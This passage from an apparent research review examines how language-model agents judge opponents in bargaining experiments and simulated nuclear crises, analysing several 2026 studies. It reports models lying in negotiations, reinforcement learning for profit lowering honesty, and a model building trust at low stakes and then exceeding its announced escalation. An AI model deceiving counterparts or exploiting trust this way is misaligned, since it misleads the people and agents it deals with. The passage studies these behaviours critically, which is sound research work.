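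The gain from the posterior is small, and Zhang and colleagues point out that knowing the hidden settings better may not help much against some counterparts. But the program does much better when it chooses its moves from the same posterior and the counterpart's rules. The posterior therefore held enough information for a bargainer to play well if it knew the rules and could plan with them. Claude Opus 4.7 seems able to use a fact ("her limit is $1.50") but not a distribution ("her limit is probably between $1.35 and $1.80"). This is another belief-action gap, and it matters for judging resolve because nobody in a real dispute is told the other side's exact limit.

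### The side that knew less did better

The scripted counterparts never deliberately lie about their limits. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies agents that do, by having two copies of the same model haggle over ten cheap groceries. In each of up to six rounds, both sides simultaneously submit a price and a message. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If they never trade, both earn nothing.

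The researchers varied whether both agents, only the buyer, only the seller or neither knew the other side's limit. An uninformed agent knew only the range from which the program had drawn that limit. Each of five models played 80 sales in each condition.

The uninformed side took most of the surplus, the opposite of what we would expect from standard bargaining theory. In the rice sale, a vendor who knows that the shopper will pay up to $2.50 could ask for $2.45 and refuse to go lower. The table gives shares of the surplus.

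| Model | Buyer's share when both sides know | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.519 | 0.701 | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.636 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.533 | 0.661 | 0.618 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.501 | 0.592 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.561 | 0.583 | 0.643 |

In every case the uninformed side took more than half. For the Qwen buyer, though, ignorance was worth only two percentage points.

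The theory that Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite concerns other procedures, such as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so these results don't refute it. The results show that the models made little use of an advantage that a human haggler would value.

### Trusting words and tough offers

GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and rated the informed agents for honesty and the uninformed agents for credulity, both from 0 to 4. Average honesty ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, where 1 means misleading without an outright lie. Average credulity ranged from 2.25 to 2.69. Under the rating instructions, an agent scoring 2 evaluates claims critically and one scoring 3 tends to trust without pushing back, so the typical agent was somewhere between the two. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead treat 2 as neutral and so call the uninformed agents mildly credulous.

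In a sale of bottled water, the selling agent sounded trusting and still did well. The buyer, who knew both limits, could pay up to $4.88 but told the seller that most stores charged "well under $4". The seller, whose limit was $3.03, agreed in its messages that water was a commodity and never questioned the claim, and the judge gave it a 3 for credulity. But it had opened at $4.75, and they settled on $4.10, which gave the seller 58% of the surplus.

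The offers explain the general result. Uninformed buyers opened below the seller's true limit in 66% of sales, and uninformed sellers opened above the buyer's true limit in 71%. When both sides knew both limits, these figures were 5% to 7%. The next table shows the average offers of all five models, applied to the rice sale with limits of $1.50 and $2.50.

| Who knows the other's limit | Opening bid and ask | Final bid and ask | Price |
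|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.62 and $2.38 | $1.98 and $1.95 | $1.97 |
| Only the seller | $1.21 and $2.32 | $1.86 and $1.82 | $1.84 |
| Only the buyer | $1.70 and $2.96 | $2.19 and $2.13 | $2.16 |

The uninformed buyer starts 41 cents lower than an informed one. It then concedes more, but it started so low that it still pays 13 cents less. The informed seller asks for slightly less at the start and concedes more.

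A buyer can open at $1.21 without believing that the seller would accept it. The typical uninformed agent opened about one fifth of the way into the other side's range, measured from the end that favored the agent. A buyer who does this for rice bids $1.38, which will be below the seller's limit in four sales out of five, however well the buyer understands the range. Buyers who know the limit rarely bid below it, perhaps because the offer would be pointless and the seller would know it. The 66% and 71% therefore reflect a bargaining tactic and are weak evidence of what the agents believed.

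Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare ignorance to a commitment, citing Schelling's point that weakness in bargaining can be a strength. The comparison is loose because Schelling's house buyer gains from a bet that stops him from paying more, whereas the uninformed agents conceded nearly twice as much as agents who knew both limits. The other half of the explanation, anchoring, fits better. The further the midpoint of the two opening offers is from an even split, the further the final price moves in the same direction, as it would if the agents were roughly splitting the difference.

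It is less clear why the informed side goes along with this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that an agent settles because it knows a mutually beneficial deal exists. But every agent in every condition could work out that a deal was possible, because the ranges of buyers' and sellers' limits never overlap. For example, a rice buyer with a limit of $2.50 knows that no seller's limit is above $2.10.

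### Bargaining without messages

To measure how much the messages mattered, the researchers removed them and let the agents exchange only prices. They tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that hadn't shown the original effect. GPT-5.2's uninformed buyers paid less than the even split by 17.8% of the surplus with messages and 9.5% without. The advantage for uninformed sellers fell from 7.3% to 5.6% when messages were removed, a change small enough to be due to chance.

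So about half of the uninformed buyer's advantage came from the messages, and the informed seller's misleading claims didn't protect the seller. The seller figures are less reliable, because GPT-5.2's uninformed sellers had an advantage of 12.6% in the main experiment, with messages. Two runs of the same test therefore differed by more than the apparent effect of the messages.

One of the clearest lies in the study also had little chance of working. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller, whose limit for a loaf of bread was $1.32, said in the fourth round, "I can't go below $2.30," and the loaf sold for $2.30 in that round. But both sides submit offers simultaneously, so the buyer had bid $2.30 before it could read the claim. Two rounds remained, and the buyer knew that the seller's limit was equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.35, which meant there was only about a 4% chance that it was $2.30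 or more. A judge who reads the transcript sees a successful bluff, but the buyer may simply have conceded too much.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to bargain, using two versions of reinforcement learning. They rewarded the agent only for its share of the surplus, so lying brought no reward in itself.

Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus and the buyer's honesty rating by about 0.35 points. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the version, and lowered honesty by 0.44 or 0.72. In sales where neither side knew the other's limit, training for profit made sellers much less credulous but buyers slightly more credulous.

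The more aggressive trained seller closed 28 percentage points fewer deals. In the deals it closed, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. That buyer may have misjudged the seller, but it did fail to keep track of its own limit, which was in its instructions. A count of bad deals would not distinguish between these two failures.

The trained buyers relied on messages to different degrees. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, removing messages cut one version's price advantage from 21.7% of the surplus to 1.2% but didn't change the other's. Without messages, the aggressive seller still got high prices, but when it didn't know the buyer's limit, it closed only 2.5% of its sales, down from 63%.

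### How far to trust the ratings

The prices in this study are objective, but the honesty and credulity scores depend on the judge. The researchers had a second model, GLM 5.2, rate every transcript. Both judges scored the informed agents well below 2 for honesty, but GLM 5.2 gave lower credulity scores, and for three of the five models it rated uninformed buyers just under 2. Across all the experiments, the two judges' rankings of individual agents agreed moderately on honesty (correlations of 0.50 and 0.64) and weakly on credulity (0.21 and 0.31).

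One of the researchers also rated 20 sales without seeing the judges' scores. GPT-5.2 gave the same rating 27% of the time and was within one point 69% of the time. This low agreement understates how well the model judges would do on an ordinary sample, because they disagreed with each other on 15 of the 20 sales.

The scale also mixes credulity with self-interest. Its description of a 1 includes "ruthlessly" pursuing one's own interest, and its description of a 4 includes acting against it. An agent that believes every word and still drives a hard bargain fits neither description. The study's main finding is about such agents, which is a good reason to rely more on the offers than on the ratings.

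Each of the five models also bargained only against copies of itself, so an informed Claude seller that yields to an uninformed Claude buyer might not yield to a different model or a person.

### A seller that doesn't test its buyer

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a retailer negotiates to buy stock from a manufacturer. The retailer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns offering a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations, 2,160 of them in the main experiment.

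Liang and Xu compare the agents with an equilibrium, in which each side plays its best response and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The comparison is useful because the equilibrium seller learns quickly. It opens with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer rejects it, the seller knows that demand is low, and they agree in the second round. When the buyer moves first, its opening offer reveals whether its demand is high or low, and they agree at once. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

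The language models took 2.98. When buyers opened, they asked for an average of 77.8 units if demand was high and 41.6 if it was low, which made the level of demand nearly obvious to the seller. But sellers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average, almost halfway between 40 and 80. This compromise suits neither kind of buyer and isn't designed to find out which kind the seller faces.

Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal. The models captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before this reduction but only 66.2% after it, compared with 96.4% for the equilibrium.

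A high-demand buyer has a reason to pose as a low-demand one, since the seller will then ask for a lower price. When Liang and Xu had a model classify the buyers' strategies, it labelled high-demand buyers as posing in 13.8% of their turns on average and low-demand buyers as openly signalling their type in 64.7%. This behaviour fits the direction of the buyers' incentives, but high-demand buyers posed least when they were impatient, which is when they would pose most in equilibrium.

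### Patience in plain view

Liang and Xu's agents also knew how patient each side was. For a side with a patience of 0.9, a deal keeps 90% of its value with each round of delay, while for a side with a patience of 0.4 it keeps only 40%. A patient party loses less by waiting, so patience is close to resolve in the sense used here. Because both sides knew both numbers, the study can show how agents act when they already know the other side's resolve, but not whether they infer it.

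| Buyer's and seller's patience | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.9 | about 13% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | about 91% | 70.9% |

The patient side did better, as it should, but by much less than in equilibrium. All nine models pulled the outcome toward an even split. The sellers in the top row knew exactly how impatient the buyers were but didn't press the advantage. An experimenter who saw only the prices might wrongly conclude that these sellers had overestimated how long the buyers could hold out.

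Weak models again broke their own limits. The three oldest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the three flagship models accepted none.

### Does lying pay?

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often different models lied to each other in exercises adapted from business-school negotiation courses. Model judges, which weren't told which model was speaking, decided whether each agent had lied. The lie rate was 11.3% for Grok 4, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

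Models often lied more when price was the only issue. The lying rate for o4-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, was 6.4% in negotiations over several issues and 46.8% in a negotiation over price alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator haggling only over price has little to argue with except claims about costs and rival quotes, which the other side can't check.

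Agents that lied more than their opponents also took slightly more of the surplus, about 1.9 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation in lying. The opponents may have believed the lies, or hard bargainers may both lie more and concede less. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give the same opponent the same offers with and without the lie. Grok 4 bargained competitively while lying much less than several other strong models.

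The researchers also tested GPT-5 against business students who had just finished a negotiation course. In a property sale where only the price was at stake, the students were always the sellers, and GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly more than half. These results suggest that a leading model of the time could negotiate about as well as trained people. They don't show whether it did so by judging the students accurately, since a firm opening offer and slow concessions can win a price negotiation without understanding the other side.

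### From a price limit to resolve

An agent that misreads a price limit has misjudged resolve in its simplest form, but knowing the limit isn't enough to predict how long a party will hold out for a better price. The rice vendor would accept $1.50 if she had to, but she might still refuse $1.90 for five rounds, so a shopper who knows her exact limit can still badly misjudge her stubbornness. The urgency setting in Zhang and colleagues' scripts is closer to this willingness to hold out, and an agent's error on urgency alone would be more relevant to resolve than the combined belief error.

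The stakes also differ between grocery sales and international crises. In the grocery sales, each side lost only its share of the surplus if negotiation failed, delay carried no penalty for the first five rounds, and at least 97.5% of sales ended in a deal, so an extreme opening offer risked little. Governments in a crisis can lose far more than what they are arguing about, and an extreme demand may make the other side less willing to settle. An agent that has learned to open beyond its counterpart's limit because nothing bad happens could therefore make a serious mistake in a border dispute, even if the same habit is sound in grocery sales.

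A price limit is also fixed, because the program draws it before the bargaining starts and no message can change it. But resolve can harden during a dispute, for instance when a leader makes a public promise that would be damaging to break. So an agent can do well in every experiment in this section without having to notice that the other side has become firmer.

The weaknesses in handling evidence are more likely to carry over. Agents' estimates of a fixed, scripted seller did not improve over ten rounds, and an opponent whose resolve can change is harder to judge.

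## Judging an opponent's resolve in simulated nuclear crises

In most of the bargaining experiments, a program fixed each side's limit before the talks began. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead put a language model in charge of each side in a simulated nuclear crisis, so each model faced an opponent that could harden or soften its position from one turn to the next. Each model also had to predict its opponent's next move on every turn, which provides unusually direct evidence of how models judge an opponent's willingness to fight.

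GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army.

The instructions also describe the enemy leader, so each model had a description of its opponent before the first move. Alpha's briefing describes Beta's leader as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent's profile suggested "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". This nearly repeats the briefing, though Payne cites it as a perceptive assessment that emerged organically.

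### Predict, announce, act

A model begins each turn by assessing the situation, including how credible its opponent has been and how well it can predict that opponent. It then names the one move it expects the opponent to make, with high, medium or low confidence. Finally, it writes a public signal stating what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal.

Both sides move simultaneously, and neither sees the other's signal until the next turn. A signal therefore can't warn or mislead the opponent about the move that accompanies it. It can only affect later turns, by building or damaging the sender's reputation. To help it judge that reputation, each model receives a record of the opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns, with longer-lasting reminders of major betrayals.

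The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that leads by 5 wins outright. Otherwise, the side ahead when time runs out wins.

### Thirty rungs and an accident rule

The models choose from 30 options, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They see a description of each option but not its point value.

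| Points | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of withdrawal or concession |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from formal protests to all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175, 250, 350 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons, set one off as a demonstration, threaten enemy forces |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
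| 575, 725 | Attack a base in the enemy's homeland, launch multiple tactical strikes |
| 850, 950 | Threaten major cities, issue a final warning |
| 1,000 | Strategic nuclear war |

Until one side uses a nuclear weapon, the program counts the threats at 850 and 950 as only 350 when it calculates territory.

Any action at 125 or above can also escalate by accident. The program replaces the action with one that is one to three rungs higher, with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15% depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knows that it was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

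### Who underestimated whom

Payne scored each forecast against the opponent's recorded move.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error | Signed error | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne subtracts the forecast from the actual move, which reverses the sign convention used so far, so a positive number means the model underestimated its opponent's aggression. On average, GPT-5.2 forecast milder moves than its opponents made, Gemini forecast harsher ones, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out.

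The main text presents the absolute errors as results from open-ended games, which had no deadline short of the 40-turn maximum. The appendix gives the same numbers for the whole tournament and is almost certainly right, because the numbers are based on about 650 forecasts. At two forecasts per turn, the tournament's 329 turns yield 658, while the nine open-ended games would have yielded fewer than 400.

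The three models also had different forecasting tasks. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran for 40 turns, and neither side went above 125 points. It supplied 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts, and these were probably easy. If GPT-5.2's errors in that game averaged about zero, its average underestimate in the other games was about 60 points, compared with 43 across all its games. Claude's game against itself lasted only seven turns and Gemini's nine, so those games could do little to lower their average errors.

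It is also hard to say whether an error of 85 points is good, because Payne doesn't compare the models with a simple rule such as "expect the opponent to repeat its last move". A forecast of the next move measures resolve only indirectly, because an opponent may hold back for one turn and still be willing to bear enormous losses before giving way.

### An optimism bias that can't be negative

Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of +135 points for GPT-5.2, +172 for Claude and +179 for Gemini. These figures average only the forecasts that were too low, so they are always positive. A forecaster that was 100 points too low half the time and 100 points too high the other half would have no bias, but would score +100 on this measure.

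The figures show how far off each model was when it guessed too low, so they don't measure its overall bias. Gemini's low guesses missed by the most, but its forecasts were 55 points too high on average. GPT-5.2 was the only model with a clear overall tendency to underestimate, even though its low guesses missed by the least.

### Six rungs can be 60 points or 675

The errors in points also depend heavily on how Payne spaced the ladder. If a model expects limited sanctions (20) and the opponent launches a full-scale conventional assault (80), the forecast is six rungs too low and the error is 60 points. If the model expects a deployment of tactical nuclear weapons (175) and the opponent threatens to destroy cities (850), the forecast is again six rungs too low, but the error is 675 points.

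Wider spacing at the top makes some sense, since mistakes about nuclear weapons matter more. But one error of 675 points adds about as much to the average as eleven errors of 60, so a few nuclear moves can determine which model looks most accurate. Payne could have checked this by also measuring the errors in rungs.

The spacing causes a different problem for the rule that counts any action within 50 points of the announced one as a match. If a model announces large military exercises (40) and then launches a full-scale assault (80), the rule records a match. But between 250 and 850 points, only the exact option announced counts.

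### Trust at low stakes

Payne used the same 50-point rule to compare each model's signals with its actions, and recorded how its opponents rated its credibility.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Ratings of signals as "highly credible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

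The ratings follow the match rates closely, so the models could tell a consistent opponent from an erratic one.

Payne argues that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time below 200 points, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points and 60% of those above 500 went further than it had announced. In one game it announced a deployment of tactical nuclear weapons (175) but threatened the enemy's cities (850).

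Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. The matching rule is lenient at low levels and strict at high ones. Payne also appears to have grouped the cases by the action taken, and an unusually aggressive action is likely to exceed its signal even if a model varies at random. Accidents add to the pattern because they occur only at 125 points or above and only raise the action. The three models exceeded their signals about 105 times, and up to 46 of those could have been accidents. But no accident could explain the whole six-rung jump from 175 to 850.

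The models also rated each other's resolve, and GPT-5.2 received the most "highly credible" ratings, at 51%. Payne uses "resolve" to mean following through on stated objectives, so a state that promises restraint and stays restrained rates highly even if it would give way under slight pressure. GPT-5.2's rating therefore shows that opponents found it predictable, but they may not have thought it would fight.

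### "Their resolve may be cracking"

In the game Standoff, Claude and GPT-5.2 had 12 turns to settle a territorial dispute. By the eleventh turn, Claude had a lead of 3.98 and was close to winning outright. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude wrote that this "suggests their resolve may be cracking". It also wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850) and, according to Payne, won the game immediately.

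Claude made a similar mistake in a contest over mineral deposits, where whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything. For five turns, GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced, so Claude expected another conventional assault on the last turn. But GPT-5.2 was behind and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", so it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

Both sides knew about these deadlines. While many turns remain, a losing side can hold back and hope to recover later, but on the last turn holding back means certain defeat. Claude treated GPT-5.2's restraint in earlier turns, when waiting did little harm, as evidence of what it would do once it could no longer wait. An observer makes the same error by learning how often an opponent bluffs over small stakes and assuming the rate will hold when the stakes are large.

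Still, a wrong forecast doesn't prove that Claude reasoned badly, because the format allows only one predicted move. If Claude assigned 60% probability to a demonstration and 40% to a threat to cities, it was right to name the demonstration. This limit may also have affected another game, in which Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike but forecast only a threat against military forces. Payne takes this as a failure to turn awareness of a danger into a forecast, but Gemini could also have rated the danger as real but not the most likely outcome.

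Payne picked out these cases too, and the paper doesn't report the average error on final turns. Opponents did seem to become more wary of GPT-5.2 in games with deadlines, where they rated its resolve highly credible 67% of the time, compared with 43% in open-ended games.

Payne says that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, though perhaps not intentionally. Its stated reasons for escalating were about territory and about time running out, and the passages Payne quotes don't mention a plan to lull the opponent.

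### What did GPT-5.2 actually choose?

The most dramatic failure of prediction came on turn 19 of 20 in a game called Regime Survival. Gemini expected all-out conventional war (100), partly because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced. According to the paper's main text, GPT-5.2 then chose multiple tactical strikes (725), and an accident turned them into strategic nuclear war (1,000). But according to several footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war itself.

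The main text is more believable because GPT-5.2 described its move as "multiple tactical strikes strictly limited to military targets", which fits the 725-point option and not an attack on the enemy's capital. Gemini's forecast was therefore 625 points below what GPT-5.2 chose and 900 points below what happened. In another game, Gemini expected 350, GPT-5.2 chose 950, and an accident again raised the move to 1,000, so the forecast was 600 points below the choice and 650 below the outcome. Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2 badly in both games, but it could not have foreseen the accidents.

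The accident also made GPT-5.2 look less honest than it was on that turn. Payne lists its signal as 725 and its action as 1,000, but the model had chosen 725, as it announced, before the accident raised the action to 1,000.

Accidents may also have affected the overall forecast errors. If jumps of one, two and three rungs are equally likely, an accident adds an average of about 133 points to an action at 125 and 208 points to one at 250. If Payne scored every forecast against the raised move, 46 accidents would have shifted the average signed error by about 9 to 15 points toward underestimation. That shift is too small to explain GPT-5.2's +43 unless its opponents had far more than their share of accidents, but it is larger in size than Claude's −6.

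### A cunning opponent or a careless one

GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude often went further than it had announced. On the seventh turn of a game about a rising power challenging a declining one, GPT-5.2 wrote that this pattern "indicates poor self-calibration". It concluded that Claude either didn't anticipate how others would interpret its moves or couldn't control its own escalation. Payne argues that Claude overshot on purpose, and that GPT-5.2 valued consistency and couldn't imagine an opponent that chose to be inconsistent.

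Payne's evidence that Claude did this deliberately is mixed. The paper presents one passage as an admission, in which Claude says it is escalating "significantly above my predicted opponent action". But Claude is comparing its action with its forecast of the opponent's, not with its own signal, and the instructions required it to explain that comparison. Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), includes a more convincing passage, in which Claude writes that its rival expects continued restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

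GPT-5.2 may also have been partly right. It played two games about a rising power against Claude, and by the fifth turn of one of them, an accident had raised one of Claude's moves. Payne doesn't say whether GPT-5.2's comment two turns later came from the same game. If it did, at least one of Claude's overshoots was a loss of control. GPT-5.2 couldn't check, because no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, even though the instructions prompted them to consider doing so.

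This misreading is about Claude's motives, which in Jervis's analysis means what an opponent wants rather than how much it will bear. It could still affect how GPT-5.2 should respond, because restraint might calm an opponent that has escalated by mistake, but one that escalates deliberately can exploit it. By the nineteenth turn of a game of this kind, GPT-5.2 had come closer to Payne's interpretation, writing that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them". It still lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude.

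### When threats failed

Nuclear threats usually did not make an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 actions at 125 points or above, which range from a statement that nuclear weapons are under consideration to actual strikes. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne describes the 25% as the response to tactical nuclear use, but the paper's figures for tactical use are lower, at 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in the appendix. Explicit conditional threats, such as "if you do this, we will do that", led to de-escalation in 77 of 285 cases, or 27%.

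None of these percentages shows what difference the threat made, since Payne doesn't say how often opponents de-escalated after an ordinary conventional move. The count of conditional threats also treats a threat as a failure if the opponent stayed at the same level, even though the purpose of deterrence is to stop the other side from going further. If a state answers a conventional assault with a nuclear threat, and the attacker continues the assault without using nuclear weapons, the threat may have worked.

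The rules also discouraged backing down. A side that chose a milder action than its opponent lost territory and could not gain a settlement in return. A model could therefore judge a threat fully credible and still escalate.

Payne argues that opponents learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats because it so often failed to carry them out. Yet GPT-5.2's conditional threats led to de-escalation 27% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude's. Claude made only 34 such threats, too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the data don't show that carrying out threats made later ones more effective.

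### Deadlines or different stories?

The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour between open-ended and deadline games is among the study's most striking results. The win–loss records below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended record | Deadline record | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
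| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

With so few games, a swing in wins as large as GPT-5.2's would happen by chance about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2's average action also rose by 122 points, while the other two models' averages barely changed.

However, Payne didn't run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In one deadline scenario, Payne told the model that its enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, Payne told it that defeat would end the nation's independence, so "all options must be considered". These instructions might have led GPT-5.2 to escalate even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

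The contest over minerals is better evidence for a deadline effect, because its instructions mention neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 played it twice, used nuclear weapons both times and won both games. But the scenario also had a winner-takes-all rule, which alone could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive.

The appendix mentions earlier games in which GPT-5.2 faced the threat of a nuclear attack without an enforced deadline and stayed restrained. Those games would be the relevant comparison, but Payne's list of the nine open-ended games includes none with that scenario, and the paper gives no results for the earlier games.

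Even the win–loss record is uncertain. The results table shows GPT-5.2 winning all three deadline games against Claude, but a footnote lists Claude as the winner of Standoff, the game in which it thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Payne has published the code and full results, so other researchers could recount the wins to settle such conflicts.

Other experiments confirm that a scenario's wording can change what models do. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), framing a dispute over Greenland around coercion raised the escalation rate across eight models from 10.7% to 28.6%. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to advise a state in 76 nuclear crises. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response, three of the models chose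 nuclear threats or nuclear use more often.

### Nuclear use in 95% of games

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 16 games (76%) reached strategic nuclear threats. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war, which Gemini chose deliberately in one and GPT-5.2 reached by accident in the other two.

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the 95% figure with a different meaning, as the share of games in which both sides at least raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons.

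*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique of the study, objects that Payne's counts include moves raised by the accident rule. If an accident raises a nuclear demonstration (250) by two rungs, it becomes a tactical nuclear strike (450), and Payne counts the strike as the model's behaviour. The critique also points out that a rate per game makes nuclear use look more common than it was. According to one of Payne's charts, no model took actions at or above the tactical threshold more than 11% of the time.

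No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times (6.9% of the time). A forecaster that assumed its opponent would never concede would have been right on every turn, so the tournament can't test whether a model would notice that an opponent was ready to give in. It can still test whether a model fails to see an attack coming.

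### Other games and newer models

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes the closest thing to a replication. League and Dawson gave AI players two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and let each side set its own agenda. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The dispute led to nuclear strikes only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve it on its own terms.

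League and Dawson suggest that escalation in these games depends on the players' objectives rather than on a disposition of the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour the explanation that models learn from a strategic literature full of threats and deterrence but with little on how to de-escalate or accept defeat. League and Dawson's results don't show which explanation is right. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which may also have affected the results.

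If objectives matter that much, predicting an opponent requires knowing what it is trying to achieve. Payne's models were told that both sides were fighting over the same territory, so they had less to infer than a government that isn't sure what its rival wants.

The small number of runs is also a concern in Payne's study, where each pair of models usually met only once per scenario. Jensen and colleagues asked every model each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions. If models vary that much on a single question, a second run of the same 15-turn crisis could easily end differently. This variability also limits forecast accuracy, since even an observer who understood the opponent perfectly couldn't predict a choice that varies at random.

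In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and several newer models on the last turn of a ten-round game. The model's side has nuclear weapons, the other side has none, and a launch wins the game with no possible retaliation. The first nine rounds are fixed. Touchent varied how much of a disputed resource each side controls and whether the instructions were in English, Japanese, French or Portuguese. The table shows how often each model launched in 30 runs with English instructions.

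| Model | Far behind | Level | Far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |

These results cast doubt on Payne's explanation of GPT-5.2's limits. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose strategic nuclear war in Payne's simulations, and Payne suggests that training made it genuinely reluctant to do so, even when it faced certain defeat. In Touchent's game, it launched every time, including when it was already sure to win. But Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention casualties. GPT-5.2 might be more reluctant when the instructions describe an attack on population centres, as Payne's did.

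Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much more like the opponent that Payne's models failed to anticipate. It never launched when it was level or ahead, but nearly always did when a launch was the only way to avoid defeat. Giving the instructions in Japanese cut its launch rate when far behind from 90% to 43%. An opponent that had watched Claude Opus 4.6 only in games it wasn't losing would have seen no launches and had no direct evidence of what it would do when facing defeat.

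## Whether the errors run in one direction

In the simulated nuclear crises, Payne found that GPT-5.2 expected milder moves than its opponents made, while Gemini 3 Flash expected harsher ones. If most models shared the same bias, an operator could correct for it, perhaps by telling every agent to be a little more suspicious. But if the bias differs between models or changes with the instructions, that correction would help one agent and harm another.

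### What each kind of bias would predict

Suppose a neighbouring state moves troops to the border and calls it an exercise. It also threatens to fight if anyone contests a disputed province. An agent has to judge what the neighbour wants and whether it would carry out the threat.

An agent that is too charitable will believe the exercise is only an exercise and be unprepared for an attack, while one that is too suspicious will expect an invasion when none is planned. Either agent could still overestimate or underestimate the other side's resolve to carry out its threat, because motives and resolve are separate judgments. Evidence that models are charitable about motives therefore doesn't show that they underestimate resolve.

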